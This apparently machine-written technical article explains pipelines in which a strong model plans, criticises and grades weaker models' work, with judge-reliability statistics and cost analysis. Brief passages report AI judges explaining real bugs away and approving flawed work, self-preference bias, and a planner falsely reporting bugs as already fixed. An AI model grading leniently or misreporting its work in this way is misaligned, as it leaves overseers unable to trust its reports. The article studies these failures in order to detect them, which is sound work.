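# Using a strong model to plan, criticise and judge the work of weaker models, and testing the single grader this creates

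## What the planner, critic and judge do

A multi-agent pipeline is software that splits one job among several calls to large language models, each with its own instructions and share of the material. Developers build such pipelines for jobs that are too long or too varied for a single call, such as writing an application or researching a market. In one common arrangement, a strong model (more capable and usually more expensive) divides the job into parts and checks the results, while weaker or cheaper models, called workers, complete the parts.

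The strong model can hold up to three roles. The planner, which many papers call the orchestrator or the manager, splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The critic identifies faults in a piece of work so that a worker can revise it. The judge, or grader, scores, ranks, accepts or rejects work. Using a language model as a judge goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). It is appealing because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, nobody has to pay people to label thousands of answers, and the judge can give written reasons with its score.

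### One task, from plan to acceptance

*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a guide to a service from the AI company Anthropic, includes the log of one small job. The worker had to write a one-page brief on the economics of public fast charging for electric cars, covering seven topics and citing at most six sources, each with a word-for-word quotation. The judge received a rubric (a written list of criteria) that was stricter than the task. For example, the task called for "demand charges" (fees that a utility bases on peak power), but the rubric required a dollar figure per kilowatt or a share of operating cost.

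The worker searched or opened pages 18 times and wrote a draft. The judge passed five of the seven topics. It failed the other two because the draft gave no figure for demand charges and cited a news site for the loss made by EVgo, a charging company. The rubric required EVgo's own filing with the US securities regulator. The worker's revision cited a document on the regulator's website, but it was a press release attached to a different form, so the judge sent the brief back again. The third version passed, 13 minutes after the start.

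A single reply there contained both the critic's instructions to the worker on what to fix and the judge's decision on whether the software should go on. People did the planning by choosing the seven topics and setting the boundaries that led to both rejections.

A model can also plan the work. An engineer at Anthropic described a coding pipeline that started from one sentence asking for a retro game maker. The planner turned this request into a specification of 16 features, spread over ten stages. Before each stage, the worker and the judge agreed in writing on what would count as done; one stage had 27 criteria. The judge then clicked through the running application as a user would. If the work scored below the threshold on any criterion, the judge failed the stage and sent comments back to the worker. The engineer kept the plan vague on technical detail because they worried that a mistake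 there would spread into everything built on it.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as planners on 400 samples from eight kinds of task. The planner could not use tools or answer anything itself. For each worker it created, it had to set a role, an underlying model, a set of tools and the part of the context that the worker would see. A language model scored the planners lowest on merging the workers' results into one answer, and Gao and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings. Merging also involves judging, because a planner that keeps one worker's finding and drops another's has judged both, though the log may not show an explicit verdict.

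### One model in all three roles

The planner, critic and judge send their output to different places. The plan goes to the workers before they start. Criticism goes to a worker afterwards, and the worker may use it well or badly. The verdict goes to the software that runs the pipeline, which takes whatever action its code specifies for that verdict.

When one model plans, criticises and judges, it checks the work against its own plan, so a misreading in the plan becomes the standard for acceptance. A different model or a person acting as judge may interpret the task differently and catch the mistake. In the game maker, Claude Opus 4.5 filled every role, and the finished application had no indication that users had to create characters and objects before filling a level with them. A version built by a single agent, with no planner or judge, had the same flaw, which the engineer attributed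 to the model's own weak sense of what a product needs. This is only one anecdote, but it is what one would expect when the judge shares the planner's blind spot.

Builders often separate the roles only partly, by giving the same model a fresh context. In the charging job, the judge was the same model as the writer and had the same tools, but it saw only the rubric and the finished file. This hides the writer's reasoning and shortcuts from the judge, but it doesn't give the judge any knowledge the writer lacked or make it strict. The Anthropic engineer found that agents praised their own mediocre work and that a separate judge was still too generous. Early versions of the judge found real bugs, explained them away and approved the work. The grading became reasonable only after several rounds of comparing the judge's logs with a person's opinion and rewriting the prompt. Nowicki and Bhat call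 approving everything the default failure.

Two further hazards, correlated errors and self-preference, need their own tests. Errors are correlated when two models make mistakes on the same items more often than chance would predict. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labelling work as the judge's own was enough to raise its score.

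### Where a verdict takes effect

The same judge often serves several purposes in one pipeline:

- Choosing among drafts. Several workers answer and the judge picks one. A judge that agrees well with people overall may still pick badly, according to work that *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) cites.
- Asking for revision. In Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the manual for the service behind the charging job, the verdict "needs_revision" starts another round and hands the judge's comments to the worker.
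- Stopping. The verdict "satisfied" ends the work. So does a cap on rounds, three by default and twenty at most, whether or not the judge ever approved. One writing tool in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) returns only the drafts that clear its rubric, so its users never see a rejected one.
- Reporting a success rate. Somebody counts the acceptances and calls the total performance. Anthropic reported that the grading loop raised task success by up to 10 points in its own tests, without saying what scored them. It's worth asking, because a pipeline that revises until its judge accepts will look good to that judge.
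- Supplying training data. Accepted answers can train the next worker, and then a judge's habits outlast the task. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one precaution, which is to reward a judge in training for correct verdicts and also for verdicts that survive a change in the order of the answers.

The two ways of being wrong don't cost the same. As Nowicki and Bhat put it, too strict a judge costs an extra round, and too lenient a judge ends the loop with the bad version in place. (With a cap on rounds, strictness can also leave good work unaccepted.)

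Suppose a pipeline handles 1,000 tasks whose correct answers have already been established by people, tests or an answer key. Before any review, the workers get 800 right and 200 wrong. The judge can accept or reject each answer, which gives four counts: right answers accepted, right answers rejected, wrong answers accepted and wrong answers rejected.

Now take the laziest possible judge, one that accepts everything. It agrees with the known answers on 800 tasks out of 1,000. An agreement of 80% sounds respectable, and the judge has done nothing. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

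κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says "right". For the lazy judge both are 0.8, so kappa is zero. The correction is also large for real judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert preferences, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points above kappa for every judge, and a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48.

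### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer scoring, which many papers call pointwise, it sees one answer and gives it a mark, say from 1 to 10. In reference-guided scoring, it also gets a reference answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* uses a prompt for this that tells the judge to compare the answer with the reference, correct any mistakes and explain its assessment before giving a mark. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a reference particularly for factual tasks, where the judge may not know the correct answer itself.

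Comparing drafts is a good way to choose among them, but it doesn't show whether the better one is any good, so the judge needs a score and a threshold to accept or reject work. Reference answers exist only for tasks somebody has already solved, so they are well suited to testing a judge but rare in live work. The rubric for the charging brief was a compromise. It had no model answer, but it had conditions the judge could verify by opening a page.

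*FairJudge* (2026) cites evidence that scoring and comparing can give contradictory verdicts on the same content. A pipeline that picks a draft by comparison, then uses a score to decide whether to accept it, may therefore reject the draft it just picked.

### Position bias and the order swap

Many pairwise judges favour whichever answer comes first in the prompt, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. Checking for this position bias takes only one extra call, which repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a comparison of systems that answer from retrieved documents, counts a win only when both orders give the same winner, so a split verdict amounts to a tie.

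Judging each pair in both orders gives two statistics. The position flip rate is the share of pairs whose winner changes with the order. (The plain flip rate measures changes when the same question is asked again in the same order.) Norman and colleagues define position bias as |P(A wins) − 0.5|, where A is the first slot and the count runs over both orders. Both are worth computing, because a judge whose flips go half to the first slot and half to the second scores zero on position bias but is still useless on those pairs.

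Judges often give inconsistent verdicts when the order of the two answers is swapped. On 1,120 pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found this in 25% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for a small Llama model. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, the average rate across eight judges was 31% and the lowest was 24%. Norman and colleagues found that position bias was mostly lower in stronger models, ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They ran their tests in March and April 2026 with the models' built-in reasoning switched off, so newer judges, or the same judges with reasoning switched on, need to be tested separately.

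A published figure for a model's position bias is a poor guide to its bias on other material. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a mild bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. On a set of text summaries, however, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 pairs on which Haiku's verdict depended on the order. It chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in only one. The direction of the bias can also change with the material. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), when GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts in the two orders disagreed, it had favoured the first text 97% of the time when comparing school texts for readability, but 3% of the time with student essays. A builder therefore has to test both orders on the pipeline's own material.

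How much does a flip matter? Less than the raw rates suggest, Brocai and Becker argue. Their argument rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text i a strength θ_i and sets the chance that i beats j at

Pr(i beats j) = σ(θ_i − θ_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When the two strengths differ by 0.1, the better text wins about 52% of the time, so a flip is hardly evidence of anything. When they differ by 3, it wins about 95% of the time, and a flip suggests that the judge is wrong about something. (The gap in strength is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two outcomes.) The data fit this. On the readability texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap on 66% of the quarter of pairs closest in strength and 96% of the quarter furthest apart. Across twelve combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the far pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how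 well the judge reproduced the human ranking. For consistency over all pairs, the correlation was 0.56, which is too weak to tell from chance with twelve points.

That is reassuring for rankings, which combine many comparisons, but less so for a pipeline that must pick one draft. Brocai and Becker used texts that vary by degree, and they accept that close pairs matter less where answers are objectively right or wrong and the candidates are well separated. But two drafts can read almost alike while one contains a wrong figure that ruins it, so a split verdict is a reason to run a test rather than pick one at random.

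### A judge that repeats itself can still be wrong

Swapping the order of the answers shows whether a judge favours one position. Other errors need other checks, and they can be divided into noise, which varies between runs and averages out, and bias, which pushes verdicts in the same direction every time and so survives averaging. Part of the noise depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or piece of a word). Lowering the temperature makes a judge more consistent, which is easy to mistake for making it better.

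Norman and colleagues give the clearest example of a judge that is repeatable but biased. They gave judges the same items three to five times at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement of the 21 judges, at 0.992, and also the worst position bias. On JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers, its kappa was 0.289, the third lowest. A judge that always chose the first answer shown would agree with itself perfectly, so they advise distrusting repeatability above 0.95 unless position bias has been shown to be below 0.10.

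A judge can also give steady verdicts because it is insensitive to changes that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then edited the claims. Some edits changed only wording or layout. Others changed the correct verdict, for instance by inserting "substantially and consistently" before "improves performance". Human annotators confirmed which edits were which. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. A test of repeatability alone would have missed this failure. These were small edits on one narrow question, so the 31.9% figure won't carry over to every rubric.

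*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* explains that when a judge repeats an error, no calculation on its own verdicts can separate that error from real differences between the answers.

In the invented set of 1,000 tasks, suppose that the judge accepts each of 100 wrong answers 30% of the time, and each of the other 100, which look more plausible, 90% of the time. With one call per answer, it accepts an average of 30 + 90 = 120 wrong answers. Taking the majority of three calls, assuming the calls are independent for any one answer, lowers the chance of accepting an answer in the first group to 21.6% but raises it to 97.2% in the second. The total is then about 119, so tripling the number of calls removes only about one wrong answer. With a very large number of calls, the judge gives almost the same verdicts every time, rejecting all of the first group but accepting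 all 100 in the second.

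## When a strong planner over weaker workers pays

Every call to the strong model costs money whether or not it improves anything, so a builder should check that the pipeline beats a single model before examining its judge. The pipeline may save money if planning takes few tokens and carrying out the plan takes many, because the strong model can then do the short, difficult part and leave the long part to a cheap worker.

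### A strong planner and a cheap worker on real bugs

In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) tested this on 200 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of issues reported in open-source Python projects. A fix counts only if the project's tests pass. The strong model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the weak one was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

The planner worked from text alone. It read the issue and wrote two or three exploration tasks, such as finding a function and reporting what it does. Workers with full access to the code did these tasks in parallel and reported in prose. The planner could ask for more exploration, up to three rounds in all, and then had to write a plan, ideally with the exact code changes. A worker made the changes, and the planner either approved them or sent them back, again for at most three rounds.

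Liu compared this pipeline with four other set-ups, including one in which Sonnet only reviewed the worker's output. Liu estimated the per-problem token counts from typical prompt and session lengths rather than from bills.

| Set-up | Solved | Strong-model tokens | Weak-model tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planner, weak worker | 124 of 200 (62%) | 6,600 | 60,000 |
| Strong model alone | 120 of 200 (60%) | 30,000 | 0 |
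| Strong reviewer, weak worker | 106 of 199 (53%) | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Weak model alone | 101 of 200 (51%) | 0 | 15,000 |
| Weak planner, weak worker | 21 of 50 (42%) | 0 | 75,000 |

The pipeline's lead over Sonnet alone is four problems in 200, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. On 50 of the problems, Liu also compared which ones each set-up solved, and found four that only the pipeline solved and one that only Sonnet solved. Five tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time. The main evidence for the arrangement is that it tied with Sonnet while using about a fifth as many Sonnet tokens. The pipeline's lead of 23 problems over GPT-5-mini alone is harder to attribute to chance, since the standard error of that difference is about ten problems.

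Liu concludes that a weak planner makes matters worse, but the setup with one solved only one problem fewer than GPT-5-mini alone, which solved 22 of the same 50. It did use five times as many tokens without any improvement. According to Liu, the weak planner named files that didn't exist or misread the exploration reports, the worker followed the plan faithfully, and each new round brought another wrong approach.

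Liu also argues that the planner's value comes from directing the work, since Sonnet added only about two points to the weak model's score when it was just a reviewer. That is plausible, but the full pipeline's nine-point lead over the review loop is a little under two standard errors, and Liu changed the review loop's prompts partway through its run.

Early versions suggested denying the planner file access and capping the number of tasks it can issue. When the planner could open files itself, it tended to read one and report that the bug was already fixed, and the pipeline solved at most one of five development problems. Without file access, the pipeline solved two, and three once the planner could ask for more exploration. Five problems are too few to prove much, but a builder can check the logs for these false reports. The cap is needed because one early planner issued 317 tasks for a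 single bug and crashed the system.

The pipeline used four times as many GPT-5-mini tokens as GPT-5-mini did alone, but Liu didn't test how well GPT-5-mini would do with four independent attempts. Some of the 11 points may therefore come from the extra attempts rather than from Sonnet's advice.

### Splitting the work between two copies of one model

A pipeline both brings in a stronger model and separates planning from doing. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested the separation by itself, comparing a single agent against a planner and an executor that used the same model and tools. The 729 tasks came from three business platforms and included ordering equipment from a company catalogue and creating linked sales records.

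With Sonnet 4.6, the split raised the success rate from 72.7% to 74.8% and the cost from $0.56 to $0.80 a task. With the stronger Opus 4.6, the success rate went from 78.7% to 78.8% and the cost from $1.22 to $1.41. Each success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so even the gain with Sonnet could be due to chance.

Some differences on individual programs were larger than the averages. On ERPNext, a program for managing business records, Sonnet gained 6.8 points from the split. Of the 24 tasks on which it improved there, 13 came from templates that the researchers had labelled hard, with several steps that depended on one another. The planner spent much of its budget exploring before the work began, and it could discover, for example, that a field's label contradicted its internal name. On other programs the split lowered scores, by two points for Sonnet on ServiceNow and by four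 for Opus on GitLab. Bechard and colleagues think that separate planning makes up for a weaker model's trouble with long chains of steps, and that Opus already does this planning internally.

Their other experiments show that a builder who compares only a single agent with a split one can miss much cheaper options. They gave a single Opus agent one general tool for calling the platform's programming interface, in place of a terminal. It succeeded on 79.2% of tasks at $0.25 each, about as accurate as Opus with a planner at less than a fifth of the cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working alone in a terminal, reached 77.5% at $0.09. Most of the tasks needed only a handful of calls to one system, so a planner may help more on longer jobs, but here the choice of tool and model mattered far more than splitting the work.

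### How much the planner's quality matters

SwarmBench, Gao and colleagues' test of ten planners described earlier, gives every planner the same pool of cheaper workers, so differences in score come from the planner. Averaged over the eight kinds of task, pipelines scored 50.5 with GPT-5.4 as the planner, 43.5 with Sonnet 4.6, 33.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 25.2 with Qwen3-30b-a3b, a small open model. The best worker scored 24.4 on its own, so the weakest planner added almost nothing.

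Haiku 4.5, which also belonged to the worker pool, averaged 23.8 alone, about nine points less than when it directed the pool. This goes against the idea that a planner must be stronger than its workers. Most of the gain came from a few tasks, especially one that requires reading more than 24 documents per question, where Haiku's score rose from 16.1 to 40.4. Haiku did worse as a planner than alone on downloading batches of files and on tracing the causes of system failures. One likely explanation is that dividing the job helps when the material is too much for one context, even if the planner is no stronger than its workers.

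SwarmBench can't show whether a strong planner beats the same strong model working alone, because Gao and colleagues didn't run GPT-5.4 by itself.

The cost figures suggest that using a weaker planner may not save money. Qwen3-30b-a3b often cost more than the much larger Qwen3.5-397b-a17b and still did worse. Gao and colleagues attribute this kind of waste to weaker planners' extra interactions and repeated work. Spending more generally went with better results on mathematics and batch downloading, but not reliably on five of the other six tasks. A pipeline can also save time because workers run in parallel, but starting more workers doesn't guarantee a larger saving. Kimi-k2.5 had the most workers running at once, but Gemini-3-flash saved the most time with a moderate number.

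Planners do better when they are given information about their workers. Gao and colleagues collected notes from earlier runs and gave them to GPT-5.4 on four of the tasks, which raised its scores by between 0.3 and 6.5 points. The most useful notes were short profiles of what each worker model was good at, and removing them lowered scores by 2.5 points on average. Since the notes came from runs on SwarmBench, the gain on unfamiliar work may be smaller.

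### Plans that a weaker model can follow

Software that passes a plan from one model to another often requires a fixed structure with named fields that a program can read. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) measured how this requirement affects accuracy. Ten models answered short questions in three ways: directly, after writing a plan in free prose, and after writing a plan in the structure that CrewAI, a framework for building agent pipelines, requires. Each model wrote its own plan. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models, and the last column shows the share of outputs that broke CrewAI's required structure. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, CommonsenseQA of everyday reasoning questions and MATH of competition problems.

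| Model and test | No plan | Free-form plan | Fixed structure | Broken outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 13.0 | 28.7 | 3.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen-7B, CommonsenseQA | 69.9 | 74.0 | 37.6 | 41.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH | 80.0 | 76.0 | 48.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MATH | 86.0 | 84.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, MATH | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 |

Orogat and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to formatting. That explanation fits Qwen-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, but GPT-4.1 lost 26 points on MATH without once breaking the structure, so there must be another cause as well. The newest models in the comparison, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, kept nearly the same accuracy under either kind of plan. However, the structured plan made GPT-5.6 take 2.5 to 4 times as long and Opus 5 take 9 to 15 times as long.

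These were questions a model can answer in one go, so the results don't show that plans are useless on long jobs. They do suggest caution about strict formats. A current strong model can probably fill in a structured plan without trouble, but a small worker that has to report in a strict format may ruin a correct answer. Letting the worker report in prose, as Liu did, avoids the problem.

Results also depend on how much freedom the plan leaves the worker. When Liu told the worker to follow the plan exactly, it solved 26 of 50 problems but produced no patch for eight. When the worker could use its own judgement throughout, it solved 27. The best result, 32 with no empty patches, came from letting the worker use its judgement on the first attempt and then insisting on exact corrections. The planner learned from the first attempt what the code was like, so its later instructions were better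 informed.

### Choosing a model for each subtask

A planner can also decide how strong a model each subtask needs, which is called routing. In *Planner-as-Router*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) had a planner assign every subtask to a small, mid-sized or frontier model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7) when it wrote the plan. Haiku 4.5 also did the planning. In their example, one database holds the number of software licences a company has paid for and another holds the number in use. The planner sent both look-ups to the small model and the comparison to the mid-sized one.

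On their set of business tasks, routing cost 44% less than using Opus for every subtask ($0.0101 against $0.0182 a task) and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, from 29.0% to 26.1%. The set has only 54 tasks, and these figures leave out one class of eight that every system failed completely. The 95% interval for the accuracy difference runs from 4.3 points in favour of routing to 9.9 points in favour of Opus.

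Haiku on every subtask scored 24.6% at $0.0039. Routing therefore cost about two and a half times as much as the cheapest option for 1.5 points that could easily be noise, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge this. They rank systems by the formula

U = A / C^α

where A is accuracy, C is cost and α sets how much cost matters. They report that routing comes first at every α they tried, but only among the four most accurate systems, a group that leaves out Haiku alone. With Haiku included, no value of α makes routing the best choice. When α is below about 0.08, Opus throughout has the highest score, and above about 0.11 Haiku throughout does. Between those values, the best system is one that uses Opus only for subtasks that depend on no earlier ones and Haiku for the rest. With so few tasks the ranking could change, but it shows how much a result can depend on which baselines somebody includes.

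Cheap early steps carry a risk of their own, since a wrong look-up spoils everything that depends on it, however good the later models are. If k steps succeed independently with probabilities a₁ to a_k, the whole chain succeeds with probability a₁ × a₂ × … × a_k. Five steps at 95% each give only 77%. Singh and colleagues measure how much worse a real chain does with

ρ = (1 − actual accuracy) / (1 − accuracy predicted from the separate steps)

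A ρ above 1 means more failures than independent steps would produce. The paper reports 3.3 for routing and 1.3 for Opus throughout, but treats the comparison as preliminary because the two figures come from different tasks. The comparison is also doubtful because routing was predicted to reach 77.5% accuracy but never scored above 50% on any class in the full test. A chain can't be more reliable than its weakest step, so the pilot tasks behind the prediction were probably easier than the real ones, which would inflate ρ.

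### A small planner that directs stronger models

The planner can be weaker than its workers if it is trained for the job. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the Conductor, to direct GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models, all much larger. For each question, the Conductor writes a workflow of up to five steps. Each step contains an instruction in ordinary language, the number of the model that will carry it out, and a list of the earlier answers that model may see. In one workflow, the first model devises an algorithm and the second, which can see the first model's answer, writes it in Python.

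The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and adjusts towards those that earn a higher reward. A workflow that the software couldn't read earned 0, a readable one with a wrong final answer earned 0.5, and a correct answer earned 1. Over 200 training steps on 960 problems, the Conductor learned to ask some workers to plan and others to check or refine an answer, which it hadn't done at the start.

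The Conductor averaged 77.3% over seven benchmarks, against 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single worker. Part of that gain comes from picking the right model, because Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-5 on two of the seven. Sending each benchmark to its best worker would average 75.8%, though a builder would have to know the scores in advance to do that. That leaves about 1.5 points for everything else the Conductor does. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions not in the training data, the Conductor scored 87.5%, compared with 84.8% for the best worker.

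This is good evidence that directing other models is a separate skill from solving the problems oneself. It's less useful as a method to copy, because the training needs hundreds of problems with known answers, and the ones used here were self-contained. A builder with many similar, checkable tasks is better placed to try it than one whose tasks are all different.

### The cost of a pipeline

Let r be the price of a strong-model token divided by the price of a weak-model token. A pipeline that uses S strong tokens and W weak tokens then costs

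rS + W

counted in weak tokens. (Real price lists also charge more for output than for input, which this ignores.) If the strong model alone would use S₀ tokens, the pipeline is cheaper when

r > W / (S₀ − S)

With Liu's estimates, the break-even price ratio is 60,000 / (30,000 − 6,600), or about 2.6. If Sonnet tokens cost less than 2.6 times as much as worker tokens, letting Sonnet do the whole job would be cheaper. At a ratio of 5 the pipeline saves 38%, and at 25 it saves 70%.

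Suppose a hypothetical pipeline uses 20,000 strong-model tokens and 120,000 weak-model tokens per task, and a strong token costs 25 times as much as a weak one. Each task then costs the same as 25 × 20,000 + 120,000 = 620,000 weak tokens. The strong model alone would need 100,000 tokens, which cost the same as 2,500,000 weak tokens, so the pipeline saves about three quarters of the money.

Singh and colleagues write that a frontier model can cost 25 times as much per token as a small one, but the prices they list differ only by a factor of 5. Haiku 4.5 costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, while Opus 4.7 costs $5 and $25. At a ratio of 5 to 1, the hypothetical pipeline costs 220,000 compared with 500,000, a saving of 56%.

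That is before any review. Suppose that in each round the strong model spends 15,000 tokens reading and criticising the work, and the worker spends 40,000 revising it. The cost per task, in weak tokens, then grows as follows:

| Rounds of review | Price ratio 25 to 1 | Price ratio 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 620,000 | 220,000 |
| 1 | 1,035,000 | 335,000 |
| 2 | 1,450,000 | 450,000 |
| 3 | 1,865,000 | 565,000 |
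| 4 | 2,280,000 | 680,000 |
| 5 | 2,695,000 | 795,000 |
| Strong model alone | 2,500,000 | 500,000 |

At 25 to 1, the fifth round eliminates the saving, and at 5 to 1 the third round does. Reviews also tend to get longer if the judge rereads earlier drafts and comments. If the judge's share grows by 5,000 tokens a round, the saving at 25 to 1 is gone after the fourth round. At twenty rounds, the maximum for the Anthropic service described earlier, the pipeline would cost more than three and a half times as much as the strong model, even if reviews stayed the same length. Few tasks should need that many rounds, so a builder should log the average number and budget from that.

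The framework itself adds tokens. Orogat and colleagues planned the same short trip with the same model in two frameworks. LangGraph, in which the developer fixes the order of steps, made four calls with 138 input tokens in total. CrewAI, in which agents delegate to each other, made seven calls with 2,677 input tokens in total.

### Baselines to run first

Three simple alternatives are worth running on the pipeline's tasks before anyone builds it. The results should be scored with tests or known answers rather than by the pipeline's judge, because the judge helps shape the output it would be grading.

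- **The strong model alone.** This is the result to match at a lower price. SwarmBench lacks it, which is why its scores can't settle whether GPT-5.4 should delegate at all. The model should have good tools, given how much one general tool saved Bechard and colleagues.
- **The worker alone.** If the worker is already good enough, the planner is an expense. In the test by Singh and colleagues, this baseline was the cheapest by a wide margin and lost little or no measurable accuracy.
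- **The worker sampled several times, at the same cost as the pipeline.** This shows whether the strong model's advice is worth more than extra attempts.

Comparing the pipeline with repeated worker attempts at the same cost needs some care. At a price ratio of 25 to 1, the invented pipeline costs as much as 620,000 worker tokens, which would buy six attempts if each uses 100,000 tokens. In the invented set of 1,000 tasks, the workers get 800 right with one attempt each. Suppose they always solve 700 of the tasks, solve another 200 half the time and never solve the last 100. After six attempts, at least one answer is right on about 897 tasks. A perfect test would pick a right answer on all of those, while picking at random would still average 800. A pipeline that gets 850 right therefore beats a single attempt but may lose to six attempts with a good set of tests.

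How well repeated attempts work depends on the task. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini with best-of-N, which means generating several answers and keeping the best one. When the task was to search the web and fill in a table, this raised the score from 6.3 to 17.7, while GPT-5.4 directing a pool of workers reached 38.7. Repeated attempts didn't help with tracing system failures. The comparisons didn't hold cost equal, so some of GPT-5.4's lead may come from a bigger budget.

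Every alternative should run on the same tasks, because then a comparison of two systems depends only on the tasks that one solves and the other doesn't. If the pipeline alone solves b tasks and the baseline alone solves c, the pipeline's lead is b − c, with a standard error of roughly the square root of b + c. If b is 60 and c is 40, the lead of 20 is two standard errors and probably real. If b is 12 and c is 8, the ratio is the same, but the lead of 4 is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5.

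## Setting up the critic so that revision helps

A critic can improve work by finding a real fault that the worker repairs, or damage it by raising a false alarm that leads the worker to spoil a correct answer. Four rates determine which effect is larger, and each design choice changes at least one of them.

### Accuracy after one round

Let p be the share of the workers' answers that are right before any criticism. The four rates are:

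- f, the share of right answers in which the critic reports a fault (false alarms)
- d, the chance that a false alarm leads to a spoiled answer
- s, the share of wrong answers in which the critic catches the error
- r, the share of caught errors that the revision repairs

A right answer turns wrong with probability fd, so answers that start right and stay right make up p(1 − fd) of the total. A wrong answer turns right with probability sr, which adds (1 − p)sr. Accuracy after one round is therefore

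p′ = p(1 − fd) + (1 − p)sr

Suppose f = 0.2, d = 0.3, s = 0.7 and r = 0.5. In the invented set of 1,000 tasks, the workers start with 800 right answers. The critic raises false alarms on 160 of them, and revision spoils 48 of those. The critic also catches 140 of the 200 wrong answers, and revision repairs 70 of those. The number of right answers rises to 822, or 82.2%. With the same rates, workers who start at 60% rise to 70.4%, but workers who start at 90% fall to 88.1%.

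Gains and losses are equal when p·fd = (1 − p)·sr, so the break-even accuracy is

p* = sr / (sr + fd) = 0.35 / 0.41, or about 85%

The same critic helps less at 90% accuracy than at 60% because there are fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) expresses the same condition as sr > fd × p / (1 − p), where sr is the correction rate, fd is the corruption rate and p is the accuracy before revision. The multiplier p / (1 − p) is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, even a process that repaired every error would lower accuracy if it spoiled more than one right answer in 19.

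The rates also depend on the worker. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that as the models producing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell sharply. Stronger models' errors may be harder to repair, too. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. More of DeepSeek's errors were in how it set up the problem or in its logic. Better workers therefore tend to raise p but lower s and r, so a builder who upgrades the workers should measure the critic again.

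### From self-correction to stronger critics

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 criticise and revise its own answers without outside feedback. Its accuracy on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but they had used the known answers to decide when to stop, so the model never had a chance to revise a right answer. This perfect stopping signal sets f to zero in the formula. When Huang and colleagues used it too, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%.

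GPT-4 got only nine of 200 problems wrong at first, but after one round of revision it had eight fewer right answers. Reitich points out that revision must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers, depending on how many of the nine wrong ones it fixed. Overall accuracy can't show the exact number, so a builder should log whether each answer was right before and after revision.

A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that models can revise well when the feedback is reliable, but that reliable feedback is hard to produce. That suggests using a stronger model as the critic. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed drafts for 116 programming problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, then wrote the final program without being able to run the code. Hidden tests scored that program.

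| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% to 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% to 84.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% to 82.8% |
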